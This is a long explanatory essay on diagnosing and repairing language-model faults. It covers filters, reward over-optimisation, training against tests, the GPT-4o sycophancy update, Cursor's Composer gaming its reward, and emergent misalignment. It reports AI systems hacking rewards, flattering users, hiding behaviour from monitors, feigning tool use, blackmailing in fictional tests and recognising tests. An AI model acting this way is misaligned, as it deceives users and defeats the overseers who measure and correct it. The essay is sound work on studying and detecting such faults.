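When the old training data contains the fault, adding good examples makes the data contradictory. It is better to remove or correct the bad examples, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and repeat that stage of training.

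Changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, takes minutes and is easy to reverse. For a model that summarised conversations, Atreja and colleagues' system replaced a general request with "1–3 sentences, main outcome, third person, brief", which helped more than any other change. But instructions may not be enough to fix a persistent fault. When Zhang and colleagues put 20 examples into the prompt instead of training on them, the model still gave sycophantic responses 35% of the time, compared with 5.3% after training.

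Some models report how confident they are, so developers can set a threshold and ignore results that fall below it. One of Atreja and colleagues' models, which marked names in news text, made 11,367 false marks and missed 1,890 real names. Their system raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, wrote new examples and switched to a larger model. Together these changes raised the F1 score, which combines both kinds of mistake and has a maximum of 1, from 0.345 to 0.810. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the higher threshold.

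Developers who repair a filter also need to check what it rejects. When people read 41 of the passages rejected by Kumaresan and colleagues' rule for removing badly scanned text, they found 37 usable. The rule had seemed safe because it rarely removed anything from a clean sample.

### Choosing a repair

The developer can work through these rules in order, because the early ones are cheaper and may make the later ones unnecessary.

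1. If the response was sound, repair the filter and keep the response out of the corrections.
2. If an instruction is unclear or a tool is broken, correct it and run the triggering prompts again before considering training.
3. If a reward, a training task or old examples caused the fault, repair them before writing new examples.
4. If the model sometimes responds well, train it on its own good responses, with contrasting examples and replay data. Preference pairs are an alternative when good and bad responses to the same prompt are available.
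5. If the model never responds well, find out whether it can learn to. Atreja and colleagues' system stopped training a small model on trivia at 48.6% because it attributed 89% of the failures to missing facts. A search tool or a larger model may be a better remedy.

Sometimes the best decision is not to update the model. The office assistant falsely claims to have read a file about 4,140 times a month. An update that prevents 80% of these claims removes about 3,300 faults a month, but if it also spoils more than 0.34% of the 970,000 sound responses, it creates more faults than it removes. At that rate, a regression test with 200 prompts would show no regressions about half the time, and the developer would need about 880 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

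For a fault that occurs 50 times a month, the same update would do more harm than good if it spoiled one sound response in 24,000. No ordinary test can rule that out. Unless the fault is serious, such as deleting a user's data, the developer can catch it with a small program and save the corrected examples for the next full training run.

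## When the model learns to satisfy the filter and keeps the fault

In the month after an update to the office assistant, rejections for describing an unopened file fall from 1,200 to 120. But when the developer uses the program that recognises this fault to check the responses that passed the filter, it finds almost as many cases as before.

| Claims to have read an unopened file | Before | After | Change |
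|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,200 | 120 | −90% |
| Passed | 2,940 | 2,700 | −8% |
| All cases | 4,140 | 2,820 | −32% |
| Share the filter catches | 29% | 4% | |

The update reduced the assistant's false claims by 1,320 a month, or 32%, but someone judging by the log would put the improvement at 90%. The filter's old catch rate of 29% is now misleading too. Applied to the 120 rejections, it gives an estimate of about 410 cases, when there are actually 2,820.

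### How training moves a fault

Training rewards whatever lowers the rejection rate, whether the model removes the fault or replaces it with a version that the filter usually misses. Suppose a response scores 1 in RL if the filter passes it and 0 if not, and the model has three ways to answer a request for an overview of a file.

| Response | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Obvious invention | 40% |
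| Plausible guess from the file's name | 96% |
| Sound summary | 99% |

Replacing an obvious invention with a sound summary raises the average score by 0.59, and replacing it with a plausible guess raises it by 0.56, so training encourages both changes almost equally. Which change happens more often depends partly on what the model was already likely to write. Once the obvious inventions are gone, replacing a guess with a sound summary adds only 0.03, so training does little to correct the guesses that remain.

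At these pass rates, the totals in the first table would mean that obvious inventions fell from about 1,850 to 10, while plausible guesses rose from about 2,290 to 2,810. This can happen without the model planning any deception.

The result is worse if the filter also rejects honest responses. Suppose users often press thumbs-down when the assistant admits it couldn't open a file, so only 90% of these admissions pass. A guess then scores higher than an admission, and further training makes the fault more common. Fine-tuning only on passed responses doesn't avoid the problem, because those include the plausible guesses.

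The remaining cases may also do more harm than the ones that disappeared. Users can open the file if they notice that a summary is invented, but they may sign a lease because they believe the model's guess about it.

### Over-optimisation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's judgements of pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's responses had improved.

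They optimised with RL and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the change in log-probability:

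log(π_new(y|x) ÷ π_old(y|x))

If d is the square root of this divergence, the change R in the gold score is

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes undo the improvement. For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score at d = α ÷ 2β = 2, where the gain is 1. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4. The RL formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

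The formulas are fits to data, but Gao and colleagues chose the one for best-of-n after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so a proxy may depart from human judgement in a different way.

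The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern in methods that only choose among finished responses.

### What later research has added

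Where a filter makes mistakes matters as well as how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that were inaccurate in different parts of the quality range. When a proxy was inaccurate for the best responses, results looked acceptable while the model stayed close to the original, then collapsed as it moved further away. So a filter can be right about most of the office assistant's responses and still be a poor guide for training if it can't distinguish an excellent summary from a convincing guess.

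Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. K sets a limit because a model that stays close to the original can't favour the best responses very strongly. M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others.

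If p is 1%, the second term is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 for 100,000. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 20%, from about 3.3σ to 3.9σ. With the smaller dataset, allowing a divergence much above 5.3 can't raise the limit, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks over-optimisation. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A developer won't know p, so the formula is less useful for setting an exact limit than for deciding whether to collect more data or train longer.

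Collecting new feedback between rounds of training also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model, each time training a new reward model on responses from the latest version. Over-optimisation shrank each round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training the reward model on data from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also reliable, whereas later rounds that continued from an over-optimised model often failed to repair it.

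Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rising score is real. They used

false share of the gain = 1 − (gain in true quality ÷ gain in proxy score)

so if the proxy score rises by 1 and true quality by 0.4, 60% of the gain is false. Two larger reward models defined true quality. After 600 steps of RL, the false share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. In one run it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at the end. True quality levelled off and did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty on KL divergence.

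Which fault grew depended on what the proxy rewarded. Neither proxy could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% and 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent, and the models trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

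Sycophancy hardly changed. The proxies didn't detect when a model adopted a user's wrong answer, but they didn't score it higher for doing so either. In these experiments, a fault that the filter missed but didn't reward stayed about as common as before, while a fault that it rewarded usually became more common. The developer could have predicted the invented details, because the first proxy already scored them above honest uncertainty before RL began. The models had only 1 to 2 billion weights, so the percentages may be quite different for larger models.

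### Training against a test or discarding models that fail it

A developer who has a test for misalignment can run it after training and discard any model that fails, or make the test part of training. A simple calculation suggests that the difference may be large.

Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones.

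| 1,000 candidate models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned | 90 | 810 |

If the developer discards each model that fails and starts again with another idea, half of the models that pass are aligned, by Bayes' rule and given the assumptions. Getting a model that passes takes between five and six attempts on average, because only 18% of candidates pass.

Suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass, training may make that change and leave the misalignment in place. In the worst case, every model passes and only 10% are aligned, the same share as without a test. The 10% figure for trained models is a conjecture. It depends on how training changes the weights, and on whether passing the test is much easier to learn than being aligned.

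Even the 50% depends on the attempts being independent, which they rarely are, because the same team designs them from similar ideas and data. In the extreme case, either all the team's models are aligned, with a 10% chance, or none are. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance of being aligned, and if two fail before one passes, the chance is about 1%. The developer would be wrong to treat a failure as bad luck, because each one is evidence against the whole approach.

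The method also needs a reasonably good test. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Several tests can help if their mistakes are independent. In the original example, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

There is also a case for training on some tests. In general,

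odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

Training on a test usually makes it worse at telling aligned models from misaligned ones, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned before they are tested. If training made the test useless but raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it would get by discarding models that fail, and would need only one attempt. This could happen if the training took place early, while the model was still too weak to pass the test except in the intended way. Training on corrected examples always relies on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, but that isn't a good enough reason to stop using them.

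The danger is greatest when a model can pass the filter more easily than it can correct the fault. According to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, penalising a model for whatever a monitor flags can teach it to hide the behaviour while continuing it.

The developer of the office assistant could add the program that recognises claims about unopened files to the reward. This would probably remove many of the 2,700 cases that pass the filter, but the assistant might then learn to open each file and still guess at its contents, which the program would not detect. If the developer instead uses the program only to accept or discard finished updates, its count remains more trustworthy, at least until the results begin to guide the training.

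### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, a fault that users themselves approved of. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The ratings are a plausible cause, but this account doesn't show how much they contributed.

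Before release, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. This trial measured their ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. But people who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in a trial too, so the trial couldn't reveal sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to its expert testers' doubts.

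OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that faults such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when user trials looked good.

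### How Cursor's coding agent avoided low scores

Cursor's agent Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on difficult tasks because Cursor discarded those examples before training. A simple score shows why this worked. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is below 0 whenever p is less than 50%. On such tasks, an invalid call was better than trying. Once Cursor scored invalid calls as failures, they earned −1, and an honest attempt was never worse.

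Jackson and colleagues describe a second case in the same account, from March 2026. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, so it could avoid a low score by asking a question instead of editing. Composer began to put off risky edits this way. A clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so a reviewer who read one conversation might see nothing wrong. The fault was visible in the overall share of responses with edits, which fell steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

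Jackson and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to catch such tricks when a model learns from real users. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a user who needs working code will complain, and the complaint helps the developer find the flaw in the reward. This seems right for code that doesn't run, but it is much less convincing for faults that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or can't see, such as a plausible summary of a file the model never opened.

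Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so the effects of a bad reward can reach users quickly, and so can a fix. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These results are encouraging, but they are not an independent check, because the reward also comes from user behaviour.

### Does learning to cheat cause other faults?

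Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. A model that learns to do this on one kind of task might become less trustworthy on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompts or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by RL on real Anthropic tasks where those tricks worked.

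The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the model was not trained to do these other things. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, so that it shows less of it without those instructions.

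The second remedy matters most for anyone who trains on a rejection log. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced Claude's blackmail in fictional tests mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. If the office assistant's corrections all come from ordinary chats, they may not change what it does when it can edit files and send messages.

Later studies found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the British government's AI Security Institute with four models whose weights are public. When the prompts described the tricks, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, even though the same prompts included a request not to. When invented documents were the models' only source of information about the tricks, the two Olmo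 models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The wider misalignment was inconsistent. The Olmo models that had learned to cheat from documents behaved badly at average rates between 5.7% and 12.8% over six tests. Most of the highest average came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. The documents may also have caused some of the damage directly, because training on them raised the average in two of the four models before any RL. Anthropic had found no such effect.

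Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable weaknesses, and the models discovered the tricks themselves. Both models learned to cheat often, and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings, but they showed almost no misalignment on the same kinds of test. The researchers then added strong instructions never to cheat, to see whether disobeying them would make the models more broadly misaligned. Cheating declined briefly and then returned, but wider misalignment still didn't appear.

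The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. Both models can still become misaligned, as they did when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. The documents in the earlier studies may have led models to associate cheating with a malicious character, or the new training may have been too short or too narrow. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish any of these explanations.

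Remedies may be unreliable too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, and found that this did not protect them from emergent misalignment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce misalignment, depending on how the tasks are designed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

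There is good evidence that models learn to exploit a faulty reward, and mixed evidence that this makes them worse elsewhere. If the office assistant's reward favours guesses, the developer should expect more guesses. They should also test whether the assistant now makes more false claims about emails and calendars, because the damage may not be limited to files.

### Safeguards

Comparing the scores of stored responses is useful before every round of training, even when the reward hasn't changed. If plausible guesses about a file's contents score as high as honest admissions that the file wouldn't open, the reward needs to be fixed before training.

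**Using filters that make different mistakes.** A judge model that reads only the response can't distinguish a good guess at a file's contents from a summary of the file. A program that checks for the tool call can, unless the assistant starts opening files without using them. A second judge that compares the response with the file would detect that too.

Adding another filter of the same kind may not help. Wang and colleagues scored each response by the lower of two proxies' scores, and the trained model's responses beat those from before RL in 61.4% of comparisons, against 66.6% for ordinary training with one proxy. Neither proxy could check facts, so the combination couldn't either. Training the proxies on more data was more effective. When the researchers selected the best of 64 responses, the false share of the gain fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 17%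 with 80,000.

Wang and colleagues also audited a random sample of the responses during RL. For each audited response, they replaced the proxy's score with the true quality score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had greatly overrated the response. They varied the share of responses audited but kept the average penalty the same.

| Responses audited | Size of fine | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
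| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, partly because a few very large penalties make training erratic. Auditing only suspicious responses gave 73.1%, but the advantage over random audits was small given the number of checks. There was also weak evidence that the model had learned to stay just below the audit threshold, though this could have been chance.

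Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20% of them required about 61,000 checks. People couldn't do that many for the office assistant, but a program or a stronger model with access to the files could.

**Limiting the training.** The developer can save a version of the model at regular intervals and have reviewers compare each version's responses with those of the previous one. When the filter's score still rises but reviewers no longer prefer the newer version, training should stop. Further rounds need fresh feedback on the latest model's responses, and they are safer when started from a version that the filter has not yet shaped. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that after about three rounds, working on the filter may be more useful than training further.

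**Reserving some signals for testing.** A simple random audit of passed responses, kept out of both the training and the choice between versions, would have exposed the misleading result in the office assistant's log. Reviewers who read 2,000 passed responses would expect to find perhaps one case or none if the fault had fallen by 90% everywhere, but five or six with 2,700 cases still among the passed responses.

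## Checking the diagnosis and the repair independently

A random audit of passed responses can reveal faults missing from the log, but only if the auditors catch faults that the filter overlooks. For example, if the office assistant's reviewers judged summaries without opening the files, they would accept the same plausible guesses as the filter. Two checks are independent to the extent that they make different mistakes, and using a different model or prompt doesn't guarantee this.

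### How much a second check adds

The filter misses 18,000 of the assistant's 30,000 faults, or 60%. Suppose the developer adds a judge model that also misses 60%. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the new judge will find 40% of the faults that the filter misses, or 7,200. If they tend to miss the same faults, it will find fewer. The share of faults that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

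where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Faults that only the new judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,800 | 7,200 |
| 0.07 | 11,300 | 6,700 |
| 0.34 | 13,200 | 4,800 |
| 0.53 | 14,600 | 3,400 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 0 |

The middle three correlations come from real judges, though on other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judge models to check labels for online shopping data, found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small one with publicly available weights.

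Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate. The most accurate judges may therefore be the most likely to share mistakes.

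It is usually more useful to give the second check different evidence, such as the record of tool calls or the file itself. The developer can measure how independent a check is by running it and the filter on the responses people have already labelled and counting the mistakes the two share.

Fresh entries from the same log are not very independent either. They show whether the model has learned more than the exact training examples, but they contain only faults that the filter catches, with the same kinds of label mistakes and often the same wording as the training entries.

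### Two separate questions

The developer needs to check separately whether the diagnosis was right and whether the update worked. In Wang and Chen's experiments, neutral text raised accuracy after the marked phrases about as much as the targeted text did, so the improvement did not confirm the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a bad update, for example if the corrected examples contain mistakes.

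To test the diagnosis, the developer can train a second model on the same number of good examples, chosen without regard to the fault. If that model improves just as much, finding the fault did not account for the improvement. To test the repair, the developer compares the old and new models on an ordinary sample of user requests. The most informative published example includes both comparisons.

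### A model trained on its own failures

Qi and Wang studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They used the labels in two public image collections to generate 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in a pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" The model gets a pair right only if it answers both questions correctly. The pairs tested the presence, colour, position and number of objects, as well as negation, as in "is there no toaster to the left of a knife?"

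According to the stored labels, the model failed on 22.2% of the pairs. One of the researchers checked 100 of these failures against the images and found 45 real model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Wrong labels are overrepresented in any log of failures. In a separate sample of pairs, chosen whether or not the model had failed on them, the researcher disagreed with only 16.6% of the stored labels.

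Three judge models from different companies then answered each question without seeing the label or the model's answer. Qi and Wang kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels, which left about a third of the failures. They wrote corrected answers such as "No, there is one toilet, not six", and trained the model on 12,000 pairs and as many replay examples. They then ran five kinds of test.

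| Test | What it measures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 failures kept out of training | Whether the model learned the corrections | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| The same questions with a black image | How often the wording alone leads to the right answers | 1.9% | 47.5% |
| 747 unselected pairs labelled by a person | The effect on ordinary questions of this type | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Four public benchmarks chosen in advance (here BLINK) | The effect on other tasks | 68.5% | 65.2% |
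| Five public benchmarks used during development (here MMBench) | Whether a version of the training does obvious damage | 77.6% | 84.1% |

The model could get much of its high score in the first row without looking at the image, so that score doesn't show that training corrected most of its faults. The counting questions use the singular only for a count of one, so answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones gets 78.7% of the held-out counting failures right. A simple program that read only the questions solved 73.2% of all held-out failures.

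The unselected pairs give a better estimate of what improved. Most of the gain came from questions about position, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. Accuracy also rose on pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, so the new model must have been using the image.

The two tests gave opposite results on negation. The new model corrected 88.9% of the held-out negation failures, but its accuracy on unselected negation pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The loss came entirely from questions about absent objects, such as whether there is no dog in a picture without a dog, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. These questions made up half of the unselected negations but only 6% of the negations in training. The model apparently learned an answer that fits objects that are present, and the held-out failures contained too few questions about absent objects to show the drop.

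Qi and Wang also trained a model on failures that the judges had not checked. It corrected 76.0% of the held-out failures but scored 80.8% on unselected pairs, well below the old model's 87.4%. It answered only 4.0% of the negations about absent objects correctly. None of the five benchmarks used during development revealed this.

To test whether selecting failures had helped, Qi and Wang also trained a control model on pairs that the judges had checked but that were chosen regardless of whether the original model had failed on them. On a final set of failures, the control scored 8.5 points lower than the model trained on selected failures. On unselected pairs, it scored 92.0%, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance. So the training improved the model, but there is little evidence that focusing the training on failures made the model better in general. Qi and Wang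 ran this control only once.

Some of the damage was to tasks the training wasn't meant to change. The old model matched captions to two similar images in 74.3% of cases, and the new one in 49.6%. A model trained only on the replay data, which was meant to protect existing abilities, fell to 48.4%, so that data was enough to cause the loss. Both retrained models had stopped describing the images before answering. Adding replay examples with several images recovered 12.4 points on average, but the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points across five runs.

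On a new collection of photos, the model also became much worse at answering questions about one object under another. It got both yes/no questions right for 26.4% of these photos, down from 84.5%. Its usual mistake was to say that the object was also on top. It still picked the right one every time when choosing among written captions, so testing only one format would have missed this difference.

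Even the apparent improvement on MMBench came from how the benchmark reads answers. Its official program couldn't interpret 7.4% of the old model's responses, compared with 1.2% of the new model's. With a more reliable program, the old model scored 85.6% and the new one 85.3%.

These percentages don't transfer to an office assistant. Qi and Wang corrected one model, with questions built from templates, and one person supplied all the human labels. A task with only two possible answers also makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. But the office assistant could learn a similar shortcut if every training prompt with the word "overview" called for opening a file. The developer can check for such shortcuts by training a simple program to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the assistant should open a file. If the program is nearly always right on the test prompts but does poorly on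 ordinary ones, the test prompts are too predictable.

### Running the old model again

Each prompt in the log led to at least one bad response, but the old model might respond well the next time. If a prompt fails half the time, it has a 50% chance of seeming repaired when it is run once more, even with no update. The developer therefore has to run the old model on the logged prompts too, and compare the new model's results with those.

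The effect can be large even when some prompts always fail. Suppose users send 1,000 different prompts once each. The model always fails on 100 of them and fails 10% of the time on the other 900, so the log contains about 190 failures (100 + 90). When the developer runs those 190 prompts again with the same model, about 109 fail (100 + 9), and the other 81, or 43%, appear to have been fixed.

*StudentEval* (2023) found examples of this in programming prompts written by students. Some prompts, which the researchers call "cases of bad luck", failed when a student tried them but led to correct code more than 80% of the time when the researchers ran them repeatedly.

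Changes in wording, like chance, can lead a model to pass questions it previously failed. Qi and Wang's old model passed 10.0% of its own held-out failures, most likely because the test instruction differed slightly from the one used to collect them, though no experiment isolated this cause. When Qi and Wang also reworded the questions, the model passed 25.1%. It chose tokens without randomness, so luck in sampling did not cause these passes.

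*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two effects for models that call tools, using a setting that removes nearly all randomness. Over ten runs, 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks changed result at least once, depending on the model. Changing the prompts moved scores about 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning did. With such a setting, the developer should spend the extra runs on reworded prompts, but with ordinary settings both randomness and wording matter.

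For a fair comparison, the old and new models run identically worded prompts with the same tools, the same number of times. The same version of the filter scores both, and reviewers don't know which model wrote which response. If the old model invents file contents in 22% of responses and the new one in 11%, the rate of this fault has halved. Someone who ran only the new model on these prompts, which come from a log of failures, would see 89% good responses and might think the update had corrected nearly all the failures.

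Prompts that passed need repeated runs too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* found that a prompt that passes at first is more likely to fail later if it resembles prompts that have already failed. Choosing which prompts to rerun by this similarity uncovered hidden failures at 2.4 times the ordinary rate for one model and 1.7 times for another.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

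A test is also more trustworthy if whoever corrects the model can't see it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this rule to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic report from August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct small models for ten kinds of misalignment, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five public benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

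The researchers measured progress as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking).

For each kind of misalignment, the researchers withheld one more benchmark from the agents. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the withheld one. In another experiment, agents worked towards a single benchmark, and the improvement did not generalise.

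Chen and colleagues then used the withheld benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for further tests. As they acknowledge, the benchmark was no longer an independent test of that method, so they used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models on almost every kind of misalignment and at almost every length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

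The check for damage was much weaker. A method failed only if its 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the old model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could rule out only a severe loss, although Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

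The best scores are also somewhat too high, because each was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points above the true value. This affects the comparison with 28 human researchers, whose best ideas scored lower on all seven failures they worked on. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

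Some agents tried to exploit this kind of luck. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from a flagged attempt. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that this model tends to overlook.

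In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result needs another test before anyone can treat the retrained model and the released one as similarly aligned.

Chen and colleagues add that the method works only for faults that someone can already measure. They did not test whether the improvements persist after further RL on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities outside mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

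### Predicting faults from past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response before its release. Judge models search these responses for new kinds of fault, then measure how common each known kind is. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurement on real conversations to see how accurate their predictions were.

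The simulation was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When a fault became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds of fault that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. Those prompts had caused faults in earlier models, so they resemble a rejection log. This is some of the best evidence that a developer should not use logged prompts alone to predict what users will experience.

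The predicted sizes of the changes were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was about as accurate overall as using the simulation, because many faults hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

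To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for the simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

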